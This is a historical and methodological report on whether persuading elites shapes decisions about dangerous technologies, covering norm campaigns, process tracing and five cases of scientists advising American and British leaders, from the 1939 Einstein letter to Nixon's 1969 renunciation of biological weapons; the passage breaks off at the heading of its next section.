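# Can Persuading Elites Change High-Stakes Technology Decisions? Evidence from Arms Control and Norm Campaigns

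## The question, the terms and what would count as evidence

Governments, armies and companies sometimes decline to build a dangerous technology, or give up one they already have. People who wanted that outcome have often spent years trying to persuade the decision-makers, and scholars disagree about how much their efforts mattered. Two American decisions show the range of outcomes. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons after scientists had urged him to. In the hydrogen bomb case, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme to build the weapon. Three months later, in January 1950, President Harry Truman ordered work on it to continue, as the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records.

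Of these groups, only the scientists of 1969 got what they asked for. They may have argued better, or they may have asked for something Nixon had other reasons to grant. It is also unclear whether persuasion or other motives explain landmine treaties and the long non-use of nuclear weapons. The question matters again because scientists, campaigners and company employees are now trying to persuade governments and firms to restrain artificial intelligence (AI).

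### Persuasion and its neighbours

In this report, an elite is a person whose position lets them decide, or directly shape, what a state, army, legislature or company does. Presidents, chief executives and the advisers who write memos for them all qualify. Persuasion means changing a decision by changing what such a person believes or values.

Pressure, bargaining and self-interest can all look like persuasion from outside. Under pressure, a senator who still thinks a missile is a good idea votes against it because her voters will punish her if she doesn't. In bargaining, a state drops one programme because a rival drops another, and neither government has to change its mind. Self-interest is sometimes enough, as when an army abandons a weapon because its own trials went badly.

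The line between persuasion and interest is the least clear. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that many campaigners ask people to see their own interests differently, not to act against them. The Red Cross had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. That still counts as persuasion, since a belief changed and the decision changed with it.

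Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United Nations and the World Bank have resources and leverage over weak states, whereas networks of campaigners facing a powerful state can rarely coerce it and have to persuade it. These campaigners can also face counter-lobbying, meaning organised efforts by equally determined opponents to persuade the same decision-makers of the opposite case. Counter-lobbying occurs in most of the cases worth studying.

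### How a norm spreads

Much of this persuasion aims to establish a norm, which is more lasting than a single decision. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor, such as a state or a doctor. It differs from other rules in its sense of "ought", so breaking it brings disapproval. A norm has become a taboo when officials hardly consider breaking it, whatever they might gain. Campaigners often try to create a taboo through stigmatisation, which means deliberately making a weapon or practice a mark of disgrace for whoever uses it.

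Nobody can observe a norm directly, but norms lead people to justify their actions. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept justifying its use of landmines in Korea in the 1990s. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to justify. Finnemore and Sikkink rightly separate this evidence from evidence about behaviour, since the US government recognised the norm and still kept using mines.

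Their account of how norms grow, which they call a life cycle, has become standard. In it, different people, motives and methods dominate at each stage.

The first stage is emergence, in which norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who work deliberately to establish a new norm, try to win over a critical mass of states. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted protection for the wounded and for medical staff through the first Geneva Convention. Self-interest explains little of this behaviour, so Finnemore and Sikkink turn to empathy, altruism and belief in the idea. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and much of that involves describing familiar things in a new way. Commanders of Dunant's time regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and he and his colleagues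 had to make that seem wrong. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and sometimes they need to act in ways that others consider inappropriate. Suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike, which suggests that campaigners combine persuasion with pressure even at this stage.

If enough states adopt a norm, a norm cascade may follow, in which many more adopt it quickly, partly because others have. At this stage, the states that have adopted it, international organisations and campaign networks praise and censure the holdouts, and states sometimes back the censure with sanctions or incentives. Governments give in because they want legitimacy (their own citizens judge them partly by what other countries say), they want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of. Much of this is not persuasion in the strict sense, because a government that signs a treaty to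 avoid being the odd one out may not have changed its beliefs.

In the last stage, internalisation, professions and bureaucracies carry the norm, training and habit sustain it, and people stop arguing about it. This is a problem for researchers, because archives may contain almost no discussion of a fully internalised norm.

The best numbers come from women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink count twenty states that had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and some forty-eight more that did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, every country that adopted women's suffrage did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it without any domestic pressure. In both this case and the landmine ban, the tipping point came when about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. The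 landmine ban reached that point in May 1997, with 60 states, and by that December 124 states supported the treaty.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure tentatively and concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip, or a way to predict when they will. Researchers find the threshold only afterwards, so it is not much help to a campaigner who has a tenth of the world's governments on her side. It also matters which states have joined. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim fails without it, and they think the mid-1997 decisions of France and Britain, both landmine producers, may have helped set off the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. Petrova goes further and argues that norms such as those against landmines and cluster munitions can spread partly because great powers oppose them. I would be cautious about applying that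 to a technology that only two or three states can build, because each of those states is critical and the number of other states that join is a poor guide to whether the norm will succeed.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed to reach a critical mass, even though its campaign was powerful and shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for suffrage. So skill and dedication can't fully explain why some norms succeed. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that causes spread more easily if they concern legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, rejects this kind of argument because, he says, chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons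 that escaped any such prohibition.

Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists Beyond Borders*, study advocacy networks, which are sets of activists who work together across national borders. They trace these networks back to the anti-slavery and suffrage campaigns and describe their targets as international organisations or the policies of particular states. Their best-known idea is the boomerang, which E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises. When their own government blocks them, local activists turn to international non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press that government. The persuasion therefore happens abroad, and the blocking government faces pressure.

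### The rival explanations

Suppose a state gives up a weapon soon after a campaign against it. At least four other explanations will usually be available.

The weapon may have had little military use, in which case staff papers should show soldiers losing interest before the campaigners arrived. It may have cost too much, in which case budget files should show officials looking for savings. Domestic politics may have shifted, with an election or a new head of a key committee changing who heard an old argument. Or the leader may already have agreed, and the advisers supplied reasons for a choice he had already made.

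This last possibility is the most troublesome, because a leader who wants cover has good reason to praise the advice. It can also cast doubt on whether the other side won its victories by persuasion. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into the hydrogen bomb, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* judges that he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. If so, the bomb's advocates may not have persuaded him of much either.

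These explanations don't always compete with persuasion. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, originally treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but a 2019 addendum to the article adopts Sherry Zaks's broader view, in which two explanations can both hold. Suppose an adviser argues only that a weapon is useless, and the leader believes her and cancels it. The weapon's uselessness and her persuasion then both help explain the decision. We would still need to ask what would have happened without the persuasion. The generals might have told the leader the same thing a year later, or they might have kept quiet to protect their budget.

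### Testing a single case

Researchers use process tracing because they can't rerun 1969 without the scientists. They test a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each step should have left. If advisers changed a president's mind, he first leaned the other way or had no view, then their argument reached him, he accepted it, and an order followed. Minutes, drafts, diaries and the dates on memos can help test each step.

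Collier insists that description comes before any of this. His example is Nina Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo. Before she could ask whether a taboo restrained American presidents, she had to establish that people reacted with horror to the 1945 bombings, how widespread the horror was, and whether it amounted to a taboo.

Collier then sorts evidence into four tests, which differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from failing to find it. The examples in the table apply the tests to a claim that advisers persuaded a leader.

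| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The advisers met the leader in the month before the decision | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | The advisers' argument reached the leader before the decision | The claim survives, without confirmation | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | In a private note the leader drops an earlier view and gives the advisers' reason | Strong confirmation | The claim is somewhat weaker |
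| Doubly decisive | A full record shows that the briefing changed the leader's mind and that cost, military use and politics did not | The claim stands and its rivals fall | The claim fails |

Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, since the same document can serve as a different test depending on what a researcher already knows. The categories are still useful for spotting weak accounts. Popular accounts of a campaign's success often establish only that the campaigners had access and that the decision came afterwards. That evidence passes a hoop test but doesn't rule out any of the four rival explanations.

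Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the same reasoning into arithmetic. It needs three numbers. Say a historian starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that persuasion was decisive in some case. She then finds a document in which the leader adopts the advisers' argument. She judges that such a document would exist with probability 0.6 if persuasion was decisive, and with probability 0.1 if it was not. The rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and asks what share of the total belongs to persuasion:

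(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

One document has taken her from doubtful to fairly confident. But nearly all of that comes from the 0.1, her guess about how often a leader would write such a thing without having been persuaded. Leaders borrow their advisers' language all the time, to justify choices they made on other grounds. If the document is a public speech, 0.4 may be nearer the mark:

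(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Now the document barely changes her estimate. If that probability were 0.6, the document would not change her estimate at all, because she would be as likely to find it either way. This is why a private diary entry is stronger evidence than a speech containing the same sentence. Weak evidence can still add up. Five documents like the speech would raise her estimate to about 0.76 if they were independent, but a speech, a press release and a memoir that all draw on one memo are closer to a single piece of evidence. Under her original assumptions, if she searches for the document and finds nothing, her estimate falls to 0.16.

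These probabilities come mostly from judgement, and methodologists have argued about whether that defeats the purpose. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept that nobody can specify them unambiguously, but think that writing them down helps to show where two scholars disagree. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, objected that the method's advocates gave no clear guidelines for carrying out their advice and neglected its pitfalls. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more favourable view of what the method can do. Fairfield and Charman's modest case seems right for claims about persuasion, because two historians who argue over whether scientists "really" convinced a president may agree on every document and differ only over probabilities such as the 0.1 and the 0.4.

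### The causes that nobody took up

Even careful studies of single cases give a wrong overall picture if selection bias has skewed the sample. Successful campaigns leave treaties, archives and veterans willing to be interviewed, while failed ones tend to disappear from the record. A reader who knows only the successes will think that persuasion works more often than it does.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter has done the most to recover the missing cases. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) observed that campaigns since the early 1990s had won bans on several weapons, while international campaigners had not condemned at least as many comparable ones. Its abstract, also posted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, contrasts landmines and blinding lasers, which norms already covered, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which no major campaign was then taking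 seriously. Depleted uranium already had advocates among veterans' groups and doctors, who had raised concerns about its radioactive dust since the Gulf War, according to another post on the blog.

Carpenter's explanation centres on gatekeepers, the few well-connected organisations whose endorsement makes other groups treat an issue as real. Autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets with no human operator, are an example. In a preview of her 2014 book *'Lost' Causes* on Duck of Minerva, she describes academics who began warning about these weapons in 2004 and made almost no progress for over seven years. In 2009 one established campaigner told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Then the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross mentioned the ethical issues in a speech in late 2011, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012. Within a month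 nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and by mid-May 2013 it had 29 member organisations, although the weapons still did not exist. Carpenter doesn't claim that networks override everything else, but it is hard to see how better arguments could explain that timing.

The story also shows that the label "lost" is provisional, since one of her 2011 examples of neglect had become a global campaign two years later. Another of her cases, the movement against infant male circumcision, has not. In a later Duck of Minerva post, she writes that human rights organisations have given it little attention, despite long-standing opposition to the practice from health workers, families and children's rights advocates. The movement's supporters allege bodily harm to a vulnerable group, with a very short causal chain from act to injury. Keck and Sikkink expected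 this sort of claim to win support across borders, but the gatekeeper organisations did not take it up.

Two filters therefore make persuasion look more effective than it is. For example, if gatekeepers adopt ten of forty causes and governments act on five of those ten, the success rate is one half among the adopted causes but only one in eight across all of them. Someone who reads only about the famous victories sees no failures.

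There is also a bias in the other direction. Sikkink's chapter in a volume from the Colombian research group Dejusticia (2018) describes what she calls the information paradox, in which activists who succeed in creating an issue and publicising it can make advocacy look ineffective. This may lead critics to write off campaigns too early, but it doesn't correct for the omission of causes that never got a campaign.

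The missing cases also affect the estimate for any single decision, because they should inform the starting probability. A historian needs to know how often states drop weapons that nobody has campaigned against, and how often they keep weapons despite a campaign. If she has read only about successful campaigns, she may start at 0.6 where 0.3 would be fair. The speech that should have raised her estimate to 0.39 then raises it to 0.69, almost as high as the much stronger document raised it from 0.3.

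## Scientists advising heads of government in private

A scientist who advises a president or prime minister in private has very few people to convince, so this is the most direct way to influence a high-stakes decision. It is also well documented, and historians can compare letters, minutes and memos from five American and British cases between 1939 and 1970 with the advisers' later claims about their own influence.

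The adviser first needs access to the leader, either in person or through someone the leader trusts. He then has to present a technical matter as a choice that a busy politician will care about. He also needs allies inside the bureaucracy, because a leader who likes an outsider's idea will usually ask his own officials about it. The leader then has to decide, which he can put off by appointing another committee. Officials have to carry out the decision, and they may do much more or much less than the leader's words suggested. A friendly meeting with the leader, which popular accounts dwell on, does not guarantee success. The physicist Niels Bohr had one with President Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, but Roosevelt did not adopt his proposal.

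### Einstein's letter and the British report

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He had already tried to persuade colleagues not to publish their fission results. He then turned to Albert Einstein, and together they prepared a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. According to a historical note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein signed the letter and also helped to write it, revise it and work out how to get it to the president.

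They chose Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, who did not deliver the letter until 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs waited until he could get a meeting because he worried that Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand the letter. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe. Sachs presented the case aloud and stressed what the research could mean in German hands. Roosevelt was noncommittal and wondered where the money would come from, but he was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. In The Spokesman-Review's version, he said, "Alex, what you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up."

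This is fairly good evidence of persuasion, because Roosevelt agreed a day after expressing doubts and repeated the advisers' reason. But he did not agree to much. He set up a committee on uranium, which soon recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, and the first grant was $6,000. In 1940 Einstein was still signing letters that urged a faster and better organised effort. That July, according to The Spokesman-Review, the FBI refused him clearance to work on the project because of his left-leaning politics and pacifism.

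The much larger decision came in 1941, and British scientists had more to do with it. That July the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The American uranium committee did little with this report until Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew over in August and pressed the case. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt approved a greatly expanded effort.

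Historians' accounts weigh the two documents differently. The Nuclear Museum calls the Einstein–Szilard letter "vital" despite the MAUD report. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, American committees kept too much secret from one another to make much progress until the British government's commitment turned them into a major enterprise. The essay's argument is stronger. The MAUD report would still have reached Washington in 1941 without the letter, although American laboratories might have had less work to build on. If there had been no MAUD report, Roosevelt would have been left with a committee that had not asked him for a bomb in two years of meetings.

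The argument that persuaded Roosevelt was also wrong about Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known this, he "would have never lifted a finger".

### Bohr's two meetings

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, made a harder request. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb was coming, without the technical details, hoping to agree on international control before an arms race began. He had excellent access to both governments, meeting Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for British atomic work, favoured approaching the Soviets, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, carried Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt.

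Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Churchill spent much of it arguing with his own science adviser, and Bohr, who spoke quietly and indirectly, never got his case across. Bohr tried again six days later in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944). He began with the success of the American project and the harmony among its scientists, and only then raised the competition that might follow the war. The letter was courteous, but a prime minister reading it in the weeks before D-Day could easily have missed the point.

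Roosevelt was warm, and Bohr left believing he had an ally. Three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire recording their agreement. In the text, available in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they flatly refused to tell the world about the bomb, code-named "tube alloys", with a view to an international agreement. They agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

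The officials who ran the project did not share that suspicion. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had discussed Bohr and saw little danger of his being indiscreet about the more secret matters. Groves could not tell Bush how Bohr had got in touch with Frankfurter, which suggests that Bohr had reached the president by going around the people the president relied on. The officials were not hostile to Bohr, but they had no part in his proposal and no reason to defend it.

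It is hard to say what Roosevelt thought. The US State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Hyde Park talks reports that almost no official papers about them were found. Another note from the same office records that after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Churchill may have talked Roosevelt out of Bohr's idea, or Roosevelt may equally have been charming to Bohr without ever meaning to follow his advice.

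Timing probably hurt Bohr as much as Churchill did. In 1944 almost nobody could discuss the weapon, so Bohr had no public and hardly any officials to support him. Less than two years later, American officials proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its own reactors. A study of early nuclear governance in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* links the appeal of such plans to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the new public standing of the atomic scientists. The 1946 plan also failed, but it reached formal negotiation.

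### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945 Germany was collapsing, and Szilard was trying to restrain the project he had helped to start. The White House sent him to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard expected the bomb to start an arms race, but he failed to persuade Byrnes, who thought having it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

His colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory then tried the official channel. Seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed a report dated 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed for any later agreement on control if it launched a surprise attack on Japan, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Arthur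 Compton, who directed the Chicago work, left it with Stimson's office, with a covering note objecting that the signers had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save.

The government already had a panel of scientists, made up of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advising Stimson's committee on the bomb. On 16 June the panel wrote that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee kept to its earlier advice to use the weapon. So the report reached the right office, but better-placed advisers prevailed. There is no good evidence that President Harry Truman read it.

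Szilard's petition had ten times as many signatures but didn't get as far. Seventy scientists signed the version of 17 July, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through army channels. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb Japan had gone out, and then passed it to Stimson's office, where it stayed.

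Neither document provides much evidence about whether the argument would have persuaded Truman, because it never reached him. The petition does show that many signatures are a poor substitute for a messenger like Sachs, particularly when an opponent of the petition controls its delivery.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, Oppenheimer and Fermi had come to favor restraint, and this time they had a formal right to be heard. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to launch an all-out effort on the "super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. Eight members met over two days at the end of October and talked to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) before writing anything.

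The General Advisory Committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned that once someone had solved the problem of ignition, only what a carrier could deliver would limit the weapon's explosive power. In the same report, the committee urged the AEC to study new plants for fissile material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not asking the country to disarm.

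All eight opposed a crash programme, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Russians built one and used it, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and they thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors on the ground.

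Fermi and Rabi's minority annex was the better pitch to a president. It gave Truman something to do about the Soviet Union, whereas the majority wanted him to set an example and hope that others would follow. Fermi and Rabi's idea got little attention in the debate that followed, partly because the committee had presented their conditional offer alongside the majority's unconditional refusal.

The weapon's supporters began lobbying without waiting for the committee. Edward Teller, who had worked on the super during the war, pressed for it at Los Alamos. Lawrence came to Washington in October to lobby officials and members of Congress. Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, disagreed with most of his colleagues and wrote to Truman directly. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, also pushed for the weapon. In a memo printed in the Office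 of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, Truman's advisers told him, "Several scientists have become missionaries for the project", and added that a congressional subcommittee had come back enthusiastic from a visit to Berkeley and Los Alamos.

The Joint Chiefs made the argument that mattered most. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* reports that they expected the Soviets to build the hydrogen bomb whatever America did, and thought that holding back would look like weakness. They also complained to the secretary of defense that the scientists had no business recommending strategy. On 19 January 1950 a White House aide told the secretary of state that Truman thought the chiefs' paper made a lot of sense. At the final meeting, on 31 January, Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he approved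 the work within minutes.

That sequence fits with the chiefs having persuaded Truman, but it fits equally well with the view in History Today that he had little doubt all along. In either case, the scientists never changed the question Truman was asking. The chiefs also turned out to be right about Soviet intentions, since Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, but nobody learned whether Stalin would have accepted the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed.

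The order expanded as officials carried it out. Truman announced only that the AEC would continue its work, and he wrote to the commission about the weapon's feasibility. Foster later recalled in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)* that Truman had also used the letter to direct the AEC and the Defense Department to jointly decide the pace of the work and to develop the means of delivery at the same time. In early March, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered the all-out effort that the committee had opposed.

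### Meselson, Nixon and biological weapons

According to the declassified record, Matthew Meselson, the Harvard molecular biologist often credited with persuading Richard Nixon to give up germ warfare, played a smaller part than that, at least in the main decision.

Meselson began advising the government in the summer of 1963, as a consultant to its new arms control agency. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he describes touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory, where a colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low cost was an excellent reason to stop. The United States could afford expensive strategic weapons and most other countries couldn't, so he saw no benefit to it in developing a cheap one that anybody could copy. He wrote up this argument,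 and the head of the agency raised the subject with the White House. The national security adviser replied that his staff were too busy. In 1967 thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson about chemical and biological weapons, but the programme continued.

Meselson therefore had reasonable access and what he calls an "unbeatable" argument for more than five years without result. Several other things had changed by 1969. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), which the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group prepared for Nixon's review, lists accidents in testing and transport, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, new arms control proposals abroad and restrictions under discussion in Congress. Nixon had also appointed Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Meselson recalls that when they ran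 into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked him, "What should I do about your thing?"

The formal request for a review came from Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense. Summaries of the files in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he recommended it and later reminded a subordinate of this in writing. Laird wanted officials to stop treating chemical and biological weapons as one category. He thought the army needed chemical weapons and feared losing them in a public controversy over biological ones.

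The review made the biological programme look dispensable. The programme cost $34.9 million a year, about a fifth as much as the chemical programme, and annual research spending had fallen from a peak of $39 million in 1964 to about $30 million. The military had eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles for delivering germs. Commanders could not count on an agent that needed time to incubate and might spread beyond its target. American intelligence knew that the Soviets were interested in biological weapons but had no useful information on whether they were producing or stockpiling them.

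Kissinger sent Nixon his recommendations on 17 November, in a memo reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). He advised keeping only defensive research, with enough offensive work to guard against surprise. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. He summarised the argument that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, that germs were hard to control and their effects uncertain, and that using them first could lead to escalation. His summary does not include Meselson's point about cheap weapons spreading to other countries.

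It is also missing from the minutes of the next day's National Security Council meeting. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to keep the stockpile, arguing that it was cheap, that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe and that nobody could verify what an enemy had. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, who had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, doubted that the stockpile would be useful for retaliation, since each side's germs might take two weeks to work. Wheeler soon softened his position, saying "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]." Laird told the meeting that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. Nixon stressed public relations and suggested that moving some of the research to the health department "relaxes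 the scientists".

The minutes are only notes, and Meselson could have made his argument to Kissinger by telephone. But if that argument decided the matter, some trace of it should appear in the minutes. Meselson (2010) wrote to the historian Niall Ferguson that he had been "on the periphery", and gave Kissinger much of the credit for making each department argue both sides of every option.

Meselson's accounts of his friendship with Kissinger do not match either. The day after the announcement, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he regretted The New York Times had called them close friends and neighbours. He said he would be glad if it were true, but he did not even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. In the Statecraft interview, more than fifty years later, he said they had already been good friends who met over lunch and, while both were going through divorces, complained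 together about how cold Harvard was. He may have been protecting Kissinger in 1969. His memory may also have been unreliable by the time of the interview, when he was 94 and credited Ronald Reagan with proposing the missile defence treaty that Nixon signed in 1972.

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. He justified it publicly by saying that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. His speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying more bluntly in private that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The private explanation is close to Kissinger's memo and compatible with the public one.

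The order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), gave up all biological warfare, confined research to defence and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It also kept the chemical arsenal for retaliation and left tear gas and herbicides available for use in Vietnam. Laird got nearly everything he had asked for. The United States destroyed its biological weapons and joined the 1972 treaty against them. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

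Meselson's influence is easier to see in the later decision on toxins, which Nixon's announcement had left open. Toxins are poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes synthesise. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* treats the two decisions as one process that ran into 1970. In January of that year, Meselson (1970) urged Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* to class toxins with biological weapons. In the interview, he recalls that the president's form listed three options: keeping all toxins, which the Joint Chiefs wanted; banning only those made by living organisms, which Kissinger favoured; and banning all of them, which the State Department wanted.

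Nixon chose the full ban. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one section of the paper had mattered to the president, "The Authority and Credibility of the President". In it, Meselson had borrowed a newspaper's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. This is Meselson's memory of Kissinger's account of Nixon's reasons, so it should be discounted somewhat. But the framing plausibly mattered, because Nixon had just won praise for renouncing germ weapons, and Meselson showed him how an exception could make him look foolish. The State Department might have won the same result without Meselson. He says Kissinger also told him the president thought nobody cared about toxins anyway.

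### Do advisers win only when they ask for something cheap?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that leaders take scientists' advice when they give up little by doing so, and otherwise do as they had planned. The table compares the five cases on the features most likely to matter.

| Case and result | Access | Timing | Inside allies | Perceived military value | Rival's expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
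| Einstein and Szilard, 1939: a small research effort | Through Roosevelt's friend Sachs | Six weeks into the war in Europe | Few until Bush in 1941 | Uncertain, possibly enormous | Germany might build a bomb first |
| Bohr, 1944: refused | Met both leaders | Wartime secrecy, no bomb yet | Anderson and Frankfurter, without a deciding voice | Very high | Churchill feared leaks to the Soviets |
| Franck and Szilard, 1945: Truman probably saw neither document | Stopped at or below Stimson's office | Weeks before use | None with authority | High, as it might end the war | Signers feared an arms race; Byrnes hoped for Soviet concessions |
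| General Advisory Committee, 1949: refused | Formal, through the AEC | Just after the first Soviet atomic test | Most AEC commissioners | High, according to the Joint Chiefs | The Soviets would build it anyway |
| Meselson, 1969–70: biological weapons and toxins renounced | Through Kissinger | New president, review under way | Laird's interests aligned; State Department | Low, except to the Joint Chiefs | Nuclear weapons would deter an attack |

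The claim is false as a general rule. Bush and the British scientists asked Roosevelt for one of the most expensive projects of the war, and he approved it. But they were asking him to add a weapon, and fear of Germany helped their case.

The claim holds up better for advice to hold back. Leaders rejected such advice when they thought the weapon was valuable and accepted it when they thought it wasn't. They worried about what they might lose if a rival went ahead without them, and money is a poor measure of that. Turning down the hydrogen bomb would have saved a great deal of money, and in 1969 Wheeler cited the biological programme's low cost as a reason to keep it. The biological arsenal was also not a failure that the army was happy to lose. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan 2009) describes advanced capabilities on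 both sides by the late 1960s, and *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the American programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years of work.

Only one of the requests for restraint clearly succeeded, so we can't separate the effect of the weapon's low perceived value from everything else that favoured Meselson, above all a defense secretary who wanted the same thing for his own reasons. Low perceived value was also not enough to end the programme by itself. Spending on biological research had been falling since 1964, yet the programme survived until the 1969 review forced a choice. Governments keep many programmes they don't much want, and an adviser can make a difference in such cases by getting the question onto a president's desk, or by closing a loophole, such as the one for toxins, that officials would otherwise have left open.

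Advisers can also try to change how valuable a weapon looks, which makes it hard to measure how much a government would lose by giving it up. Oppenheimer's committee tried this in 1949 when it argued that ordinary atomic bombs were enough for retaliation without the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs told Truman the opposite, and he accepted their judgment on a military question. Nixon's own defense secretary told him that biological weapons deterred nobody, and the general who disagreed offered little resistance.

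## Expert communities that worked across rival states

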